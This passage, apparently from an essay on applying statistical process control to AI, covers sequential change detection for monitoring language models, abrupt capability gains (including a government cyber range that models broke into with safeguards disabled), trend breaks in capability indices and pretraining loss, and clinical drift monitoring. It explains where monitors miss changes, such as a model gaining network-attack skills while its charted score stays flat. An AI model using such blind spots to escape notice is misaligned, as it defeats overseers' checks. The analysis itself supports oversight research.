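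A change in an unexpected direction is harder to detect. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes a hypothetical classifier whose drift should take about 92 observations to detect. If the drift is in a direction the designer didn't anticipate, the evidence stops growing, and the paper treats this as a reason to reconsider the design. But evidence also doesn't grow when nothing has changed, so a stall alone doesn't show that something is wrong.

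A generalized likelihood-ratio test doesn't require guessing the new failure rate in advance. After every reading, it uses whichever combination of change point and new failure rate best fits the data. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Lorden proved this test achieves the same logarithmic law whatever the new rate is, for a broad family of distributions that includes pass/fail results. Another option is to average the evidence over many possible new rates.

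The maximising version has no simple running total, so it generally has to keep and reprocess all the old data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that looking only at a recent window solves this, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. Reprocessing is hardly a problem for our company, because even 2,500 days of testing produces only 2,500 daily counts, which a laptop can search in a moment. It is a more serious problem for a provider that monitors millions of conversations.

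### When failures come in clusters

Dependence between prompts can do more harm than a bad guess. Suppose the 400 prompts are really 200 pairs of near-duplicates whose members always pass or fail together. The average failure rate is still 2 per cent, but each failing pair adds 2.2 to the total at once. With the threshold at 9.85, the expected time to a false alarm falls from nearly seven years to a month or two.

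The company could fix this problem by counting each pair once. For dependent data more generally, Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM that compares each reading with what we would expect from the earlier ones. Under certain conditions it follows the same logarithmic law, with the long-run average evidence per reading in place of *D*. But using it requires knowing how the readings depend on each other both before and after the change, and nobody has a reliable formula for that in conversations with a language model.

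Anytime-valid methods assume less about the data. Their guarantees hold however often someone checks the results and whenever they decide to stop. The e-detector of Shin and colleagues is the version for detecting changes. It is a running quantity *M* that starts at zero, never goes negative, and satisfies

E[*M* at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution that counts as "no change". If the alarm goes off when *M* reaches one million, then the expected value of *M* at the alarm is at least a million, and so the expected waiting time must be too. The readings don't have to be independent or follow a known distribution.

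The Shiryaev–Roberts chart above is already an e-detector, and the guarantee holds, if every prompt has at most a 2 per cent chance of failing given everything that came before it. A failure multiplies the evidence by 3 and a pass multiplies it by 0.959, so at that failure rate or below, the average multiplier is at most 1. A fixed list that includes a few very hard prompts breaks this condition. Drawing each prompt at random from a large pool restores it, as long as the model is unchanged and doesn't remember earlier tests.

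Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's game results, which were too irregular for a standard model. They assumed only that no game's points difference exceeded 80, and counted an average difference of −1 or below as "no change". Their e-detector, set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

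This generality can make detection slower. If the company can't rely on independence, it has to use the guaranteed threshold of one million for its CUSUM, which is 13.8 on the logarithmic scale instead of 9.85. The delay in detecting a rise to 6 per cent then grows from about 330 prompts to 480. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form in this situation because, at the same threshold, it never signals later than CUSUM.

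E-detectors also address a weakness of the ARL, which can be high even when an early false alarm is likely. For example, a rule that has an even chance of a false alarm on the first prompt, and otherwise gives one after two million prompts, has an ARL of about a million. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that for an e-detector with a threshold of *b*, the probability of a false alarm within the first *t* readings is at most *t*/*b*. The company's chance of a false alarm in the first year, or 146,000 prompts, is therefore at most 14.6 per cent.

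A stricter aim is to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. Ordinary tests fail at this because a test designed for a single look will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in the evaluation of language models. A rolling test that the paper calls the industry default gave false alarms on 75 per cent of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67 per cent in another. An anytime-valid test did so on at most 3 per cent and still caught between 83 and 100 per cent of the real drifts. Shin and colleagues note that under this stricter guarantee the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit.

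These guarantees still depend on a correct description of "no change." *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed data from deployed forecasting systems through e-detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The data didn't meet the detectors' assumptions, and switching to a different detector didn't help. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data, which the company could measure by running its chart on a model it knows hasn't changed.

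### Is trustworthy deployment a problem of process control?

Yao Xie, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, argued in June 2026 that statisticians should treat the trustworthy deployment of language models as a process control problem. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* begins with the claim that the unit of study should be a whole series of interactions, because each interaction can affect the next. An interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback. The analyst scores each one for a property such as reliability or safety, then applies a stopping rule that raises an alarm when the scores appear to have changed. An alarm may lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

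The theory supports much of Xie's argument. If a score is available and its normal behaviour is predictable, a large change will show up quickly. Methods also exist for dependent data and for changes of unknown size. But Xie's essay is a short discussion piece with no experiments, and choosing the score is the difficult step.

Turning an answer into a score can lose information about a change but can't add any. If the change doesn't affect the distribution of the scores, the divergence *D* is zero and the delay, ln(ARL)/*D*, is infinite. This happens when an assistant learns to find security holes while its failure count stays the same, however abruptly it learns.

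Xie doesn't claim that one score is enough for everything, and the scoring rule can change over time, provided that each interaction's rule depends only on what came before it. A team could therefore add a test for security holes as soon as it learned that such an ability was possible. It could also watch many scores at once, which creates its own problems with alarms but adds little delay. Averaging the e-detectors for a thousand scores of the same answers raises the threshold for any one of them by a factor of a thousand. For a score whose failure rate jumps from 2 to 20 per cent, this adds only about 23 prompts to the delay. But the alarm can go off only if somebody has already thought of a score that the ability affects.

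The essay's abstract presents trustworthy deployment as a problem of process control, while its body makes the weaker claim that sequential monitoring is one important statistical layer. The theory of change detection supports the weaker claim. The stronger one would also require a way to decide what to measure, which none of the theorems provides.

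## Abrupt capability gains: how sudden they are and how well they can be seen

The second premise of the case against process control is that AI systems are not stable for long enough, and new models are the strongest evidence for it. A frozen model behaves fairly predictably on fixed prompts, but its successor may do things the earlier model could not. How sudden these gains look depends heavily on what one plots. A single ability can go from absent to reliable between two releases, while an index that averages many abilities has mostly followed straight lines since 2022, with an occasional change in slope.

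### Sharp jumps and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some benchmarks, models up to a certain size did no better than guessing, while larger ones did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the gain.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these jumps, because many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. Take a sum with a forty-digit answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁴⁰:

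| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |

For the same models, the first column rises steadily while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Both scoring methods are valid. An answer with 38 correct digits is useless to someone who needs the correct sum, so for that person the jump is real. But the digit-by-digit score could have given advance notice of it. If the objection covered every case, monitoring for abrupt gains would mostly require giving partial credit.

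### Luck in training

Researchers who study the effect of model size usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

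A plot with one model per size can therefore show a jump by chance. The curve rises sharply if one model belongs to the failing group and the next largest belongs to the successful group, but gently if both belong to the successful group. Across all the seeds, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of models that scored above 20 per cent mostly grew gradually. Among the smallest models, however, a successful group appeared suddenly once the models had three layers.

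To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst digit, a continuous measure that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct digit. The two groups still appeared under this measure.

For a test closer to a real language model, they then took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the expected score from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around that level or better.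 A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10 per cent exam questions. The smaller model's losses at 10 per cent also formed two groups, and the probability of such a clear split arising by chance was below 0.001 in a statistical test.

These experiments are modest. The addition models are tiny, the Qwen runs only imitate separate training runs, and what appeared and disappeared in them was mostly the tendency to answer in the right format. Training a frontier model 80 times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how often frontier models' abilities depend on chance.

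If random seeds often determine whether a model gains an ability, some abrupt gains are common-cause variation in Shewhart's sense, because random seeds are an ordinary part of training. The usual control limits work badly for such an ability. Suppose 30 per cent of training runs produce a model that scores 90 on some test, and the rest produce one that scores 2. The average is 28 and the standard deviation is 40, so three-sigma limits run from −93 to 149, and no possible score can raise an alarm. The share of successful runs would be better to chart, but estimating it takes many runs.

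Chance also partly determines when a model learns something. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and should predict 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The successful models learned it at scattered points in training, though larger ones did so earlier on average. The probability they gave to the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between consecutive saved copies. For most of training those copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so such a jump takes less than 1 per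 cent of the run.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much weight each earlier word gets in predicting the next one. The important heads weighted earlier words almost evenly before the leap, but afterwards put their weight on a few relevant positions, such as the previous number or the place to copy from. To test whether this change caused the leap, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to sixteen heads from the model just after the leap into the model just before it. The earlier model could then do most of the task, so the attention patterns were the main thing it lacked.

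They saw the same process in an artificial task where each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped in steps, and each drop they examined corresponded to the model learning the rule for one output bit. When they pushed the model's attention toward the correct input bits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

The steps are easy to see when there are only sixteen rules to learn. If a model learned ten thousand such skills, each suddenly and at its own random time, its average loss would look smooth. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that no single ability has jumped. The customer-facing assistant that learns to find security holes could be built on a model that is exactly on the overall trend.

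### A jump on a simulated network

The ability to break into simulated company networks recently jumped between model versions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

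AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the network had no intentionally planted route in. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access. Public users have the safeguards on, so they might see a smaller change between versions, or none.

Breaking into a network is an all-or-nothing result, so the arithmetic of the forty-digit sum applies here too. If an attack has twenty steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80 to 99 per cent raises its chance of completing the attack from about 1 per cent to 82 per cent. Eleven successes in eleven runs are good evidence of a success rate above 76 per cent, but they don't show whether the underlying skill rose suddenly or gradually. A record of how far each failed attempt got would help to settle that.

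Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they look that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds 22 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing twelve attempts in a row. If a model succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success.

The success rate also became uninformative at the top of its range. Both Astra models scored 100 per cent, but the median time for a successful attack fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. A chart of success rates would have shown the jump from Sol to GPT-6 Astra but not this later improvement.

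### The frontier as a time series

Broad averages are more regular. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks to put models on one scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. One can plot the best score at each date and look for a change in slope.

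Finding a change this way is too easy, because a bent line has more parameters to adjust than a straight one and so always fits at least as well. A commenter raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, and pointed out that one could use the extra parameter just to fit the last data point.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest four or five points and measured how well each predicted later models. They then added one more point and repeated the process. Errors in predictions up to six months ahead counted most. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working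 before they answer, and for all other models.

Epoch fitted the eight curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three measures had accelerated, and the pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across them. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2.

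WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no speed-up, may be an important exception. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that sped up depend mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. However, the WeirdML V2 data cover only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up there too.

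It is harder to date an acceleration than to detect one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration of the ECI to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024. The April date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the earliest reasoning model in Epoch's table, so it places the acceleration before the reasoning models that supposedly caused it. Perhaps a different change in training came first. One LessWrong commenter suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, already owed its programming skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The date could also be imprecise.

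A rough calculation suggests how imprecise. If we fit one line before the bend and one after, and take their crossing point as the date, its standard error is about

(*σ*/Δ) × √(4/*n*₁ + 4/*n*₂),

where *σ* is the typical distance of a model from its line, Δ is the change in slope, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of models on each side. Epoch's table suggests slopes of roughly 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, so Δ is 7. Only five models set a new record between December 2021 and March 2024. With five on each side and a *σ* of 2 points, the standard error is just over four months, and a 95 per cent range extends more than eight months either way. The true range is probably wider, since GPT-3.5 alone beat the previous record by almost nine points and Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4 spans eighteen.

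We can use the same numbers to see why bends take so long to notice. After the break, the gap between the new line and the old one grows by 7 points a year. It therefore takes ten months for a typical new model to be 6 points, or three standard deviations, above the old line, even if we know that line exactly. Adding up evidence over time, as a CUSUM does, would help, but only a handful of models set records each year, so there is little evidence to add up.

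Actual delays were similar or longer. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's figures, METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but based on only six data points. METR published that report in March 2025, and in January 2026 it published an update that confirmed the faster trend. Epoch's table for the ECI break includes a model released on 17 December 2025.

| Series | Estimated break | Report | Delay |
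|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | METR's tentative mention, March 2025 | 5 months |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | METR's confirmation, January 2026 | 15 months |
| ECI | April 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate, December 2025 or later | At least 20 months |

If the speed-up really began in April 2024, METR's first mention of it came eleven months later rather than five.

Pooling several developers in one series can also hide what happened. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 bend in the ECI came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, a similar speed-up to OpenAI's. On this view, each company sped up once, probably when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning,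 rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Charting each developer separately would show this, but each chart would have even fewer data points.

Even the kind of change can be unclear. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's plot of a capability index for Anthropic's models, using different trend lines and subsets of models. A trend line with only a jump fit the data poorly, as METR had found. But a line that jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier slope, fit quite well.

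The second premise is too strong for broad indices. The frontier ECI rose at a roughly constant rate before its 2024 bend and, according to nostalgebraist, has done so since. A trend that lasts two years is stable enough to chart. But it is much less useful for protection, because a new break may be a year old before anyone can confirm it, and one dangerous ability can appear without moving the average.

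### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss offers a more direct view of what developers are building. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text before seeing it and *N* is the number of pieces. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and argued that progress on this measure is key to understanding advances in AI.

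Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had listed since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the change than in the four years before it.

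The analysis appeared on the METR website nine months after the estimated bend, but only two days after OpenAI released the numbers. OpenAI had the measurements throughout, and outsiders were delayed because the data were private, not because the statistical analysis was slow.

The cause of the bend is disputed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries it may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself describes the test text as small and that its figures may not correct for a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, so the switch alone can't explain a bend in 2026, though it could have exaggerated the contrast. If the new tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, which would hide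 some of the progress before 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, prefers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that had been waiting for it. An OpenAI executive had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. It also fits Mowshowitz's observation that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Another candidate is that AI tools have begun to speed up AI research, which nostalgebraist describes as the usual explanation for Anthropic's later bend.

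A control chart can't show whether faster progress comes from a backlog of research or from help from AI. The alarm doesn't depend on this distinction, since both are special causes. The forecast does, because progress should slow again once a backlog runs out, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve.

Other indices show no bend in early 2026. METR proposed a reason in a research note of 5 December 2026, which the Swedish news site Techkoll summarises in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ both in how well they predict the next piece of text and in how well they use many pieces of output to work through a problem. The ECI and METR's own capability index let models write at length, so progress in the second skill can raise scores while the loss barely moves. METR thinks the balance between the two skills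 has varied across OpenAI's models.

Part of this is well supported. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. However, this pair only shows capability rising without a fall in loss. In 2026 the loss fell much faster while the capability indices rose at their old pace, so gains from working longer would have had to slow at about the same time. That may have happened, but METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis. The size of the mismatch is also uncertain, since Techkoll gives METR's full range for the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

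### Signs that come before a jump

A leading indicator would change long enough before an ability appeared for someone to act. Pretraining loss has the right timing, because a developer can measure it long before release. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A threshold on loss would therefore have given no warning of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Nobody has a table that converts loss into particular abilities, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

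Developers may be able to detect a specific ability earlier by testing small models. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a few models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. A developer could train many cheap models with different random seeds and look for early successes. If 2 per cent of training runs succeed at a given size, 150 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Developers can apply the same approach to an existing model by giving it many attempts at one task. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of $168 per attempt, 300 attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, which a national institute or a large developer could afford for a few important tests.

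A fine-tuning probe gives a model a little extra training on the task in question. Success afterwards suggests that the model was already close to having the ability, and that its successor might not need the extra training. The Qwen experiment gives this some support, because a larger share of exam questions in the training mix had much the same effect as a larger model. However, Zhao and colleagues weren't testing a warning system, and learning an answer format is very different from learning to attack a network. A probe could also give false alarms by teaching an ability that no successor would have learned without the extra training.

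Measurements inside the model are less promising for forecasting so far. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found changed at the same time as the ability appeared, and they had to use patterns from the later copy of the model to bring out the ability in the earlier one. Their results do support testing during training. If an ability appears halfway through a run, a developer who tests saved copies has the second half of the run to respond. An outside evaluator who gets the finished model has only the time before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch.

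A known change in how a developer trains its models may be the most useful sign of an abrupt capability gain, and it requires no statistics. Epoch's best-fitting curve depended on a label, "reasoning model", that was public on the day o1-preview came out, months before the bend was visible in any index. Shewhart treated such knowledge as a reason to stop trusting old limits. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on what OpenAI told it about expected capabilities and training, but METR still could not rule out a significant break in the trend from, for example, an algorithmic breakthrough. Many new training methods presumably leave the trend unchanged, and until someone counts them, nobody can say how often this sign would be a false alarm.

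## Distribution shift: an unchanged model in changing conditions

Distribution shift, a change in a model's inputs or in the right answers to them, is another reason to doubt that AI systems stay stable long enough to chart. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals already used control charts for other purposes and many of their AI models stay fixed for years.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

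*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. It uses a patient's current blood pressure and heart rate (the inputs, *X*) to predict whether the pressure will fall below 65 mmHg in the next 15 minutes (the outcome, or label, *Y*).

Covariate shift is a change in how common different inputs are, P(*X*), while the chance of each outcome given the inputs, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. If the hospital opens a trauma unit, more patients will arrive with low blood pressure and a fast pulse, but a given pair of readings may carry the same risk as before.

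Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(*Y*), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(*X* | *Y*), stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses this definition. Suppose surgeons take on longer operations and the share of patients who have low-pressure episodes rises from 5 to 10 per cent, but readings look the same as before both in patients about to have an episode and in the others. The system still catches, say, 80 per cent of episodes and wrongly warns about 10 per cent of the other patients. But the share of its warnings that are correct rises from 30 to 47 per cent, and its risk estimates are now too low. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 2.1, the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, corrects the estimates.

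Concept drift, also called concept shift, is a change in P(*Y* | *X*). If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the same readings may lead to fewer episodes. Label shift usually changes P(*Y* | *X*) too, but a single multiplier can correct that change, while concept drift may require a new model.

### When a shift does harm

A model's average error rate depends on how often it gets each type of input and how often it is wrong about that type. Covariate shift changes only the first. Suppose the warning system is wrong about 2 per cent of patients under fifty and 10 per cent of older ones. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is 6 per cent. If patients under fifty become 80 per cent of the total, the error rate falls to 3.6 per cent, so a large change in the inputs has improved the system's performance.

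Concept drift can do the opposite. If a new infection raises the error rate for younger patients from 2 to 12 per cent, the average rises from 6 to 11 per cent even if the patients' ages and readings do not appear to change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age. An increase in young adults would be harmless because the training data included many of them. Harm could occur if patients were much older than those in the training data, or if a microbe caused unusually severe illness in children.

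An experiment on chest X-rays produced a change that was detectable but harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used two public models that turn each image into 1,024 numbers and then compute 18 output scores from them. They altered the 1,024 numbers only in directions that don't affect this last step, so all 18 scores stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A test on a summary of the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on five of the output scores raised none.

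They also distorted the images in thirty ways, such as blurring and rotating them. The internal test signalled in 97 per cent of cases and the output test in 52 per cent, but neither figure measures harm. The change in the average output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities became, but the internal numbers better predicted how much worse the models got at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. Both models fell below the researchers' own minimum standard, although two better models gave the same result in the experiment with unchanged outputs.

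Performance charts can miss changes in inputs, too. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* studied X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the images had changed.

### Quality improvement for algorithms

Feng and colleagues proposed that hospitals extend their quality improvement work to algorithms, through units they call AI-QI. Even a good model for predicting blood pressure makes errors, because blood pressure is partly unpredictable. These errors are common-cause variation, while a new disease or treatment guideline is a special cause. The unit would learn about some special causes in advance, for example by subscribing to hospital mailing lists, and would use control charts to detect the rest.

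The proposal has separate charts for outcomes, inputs, and the relationship between them. Staff can track that relationship through the model's prediction errors. After an alarm, the unit would group possible causes by type on a fishbone diagram, a standard quality-improvement tool. It would then work with doctors, IT staff and the model's developer to correct the data or update the model.

In a small simulation, Feng and colleagues introduced a change at the thirtieth patient. They shifted the average starting blood pressure and, more strongly, the relationship between readings and outcomes. The monitoring method raised an alarm at the thirty-fifth patient. The simulation illustrates the method but provides little evidence about real hospitals, and Feng and colleagues note that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on medical data.

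Some deployed AI models have been stable enough for control charts. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide and found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019, which is ample time to collect a baseline. The researchers analysed the change from 2019 to 2020 separately, as sudden drift.

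Hospitals have been slow to start monitoring AI tools after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1 per cent of a national sample of US hospitals did some post-deployment monitoring in 2024, but most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection.

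### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Predicting a patient's outcome may change it, whereas a machine part stays the same when someone predicts that it will be defective. If staff respond to the system's warning of low blood pressure by giving fluids or drugs, and the pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective the system is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

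Treatment also affects which patients can be used to check the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to need readmission if they get no follow-up appointment. Half have an 80 per cent risk and half a 60 per cent risk, so 70 of the 100 would return without an appointment. Doctors give appointments mostly to the higher-risk patients, leaving 10 of them and 40 of the lower-risk patients without one. About 32 of those 50 return, so the model seems to be right 64 per cent of the time instead of 70.

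Weighting can correct this. The sicker patients had a one in five chance of going without an appointment, so each one who went without counts as five patients, while each of the other patients who went without counts as 1.25. The estimate is then 70 per cent again. But the correction fails if doctors give every sicker patient an appointment, because there are then no sicker patients without one to weight.

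Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared six ways of monitoring such a readmission model, all based on CUSUM charts. They combined three criteria with two sources of data. The criteria were:

- Across all patients, the model's predictions of readmission and of no readmission must each be right often enough.
- The same must be true within each chosen subgroup of patients.
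- The predicted risks must not be overconfident for any subgroup, so that patients with a predicted risk of 90 per cent, for example, really do return about that often.

The data came either from ordinary care, where doctors choose who gets an appointment, or from care in which appointments are assigned partly at random. The researchers also tested a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment.

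They simulated patients whose risk depended on two characteristics, trained a model on 5,000 of them and froze it. At the 500th monitored patient, they moved the true risks 10 or 20 percentage points closer to the middle, which made the model overconfident. The change affected everyone, a subgroup that the charts tracked, or one that only partly matched the tracked groups. It applied either to patients with an appointment or to those without. Each chart had at most a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points.

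Checking for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the properly adjusted methods, and its lead tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two criteria beat the other in every setting. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments but slowed it when the change affected those without, because ordinary care already left more patients without an appointment.

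The naive chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped as soon as doctors began acting on its predictions. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

Feng and colleagues concluded that checking for overconfidence with data from ordinary care was a reasonable choice. This is convenient because nobody has to randomise treatment, but it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. If doctors give appointments to patients who look frail but don't record the frailty, the control chart can be wrong, and nobody can detect the error from the data.

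### Charts on unfamiliar images

Control charts can also detect inputs that a model was not trained to handle. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, several of them at the FDA, measured how similar each new image was to the average training image and charted the result. They compared the images using features that a neural network had learned.

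In one simulation, a clinic processed 100 CT images a day for 60 days. At first, up to 1 per cent of the images showed the body from the wrong angle, and after a month the share rose to between 3 and 5 per cent. A CUSUM chart signalled two days later. On a Shewhart chart, the daily average went outside the limits on day 37, then returned inside them. In a similar test with chest X-rays, the CUSUM chart took one day to detect a rise in images of other types.

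The results for the CT images depended heavily on the choice of features. With features from a network trained to recognise the angle, the method caught 98 per cent of the wrong images but flagged 15 per cent of the correct ones. With features from a network trained only to reproduce images, it caught 1.4 per cent of the wrong ones. In another test, a CUSUM chart quickly detected children's X-rays among those of adults, but it gave several false alarms beforehand, partly because teenagers' X-rays resemble adults'. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, the journal version of the study, adds that CUSUM suits small, gradual changes better than methods that use only a recent window of data.

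*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to clinical use by charting two commercial X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. The charts tracked how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, so they did not require the correct diagnoses. Most rates stayed stable, and the charts produced four signals. Each chart had about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If each product reported twenty findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four signals.

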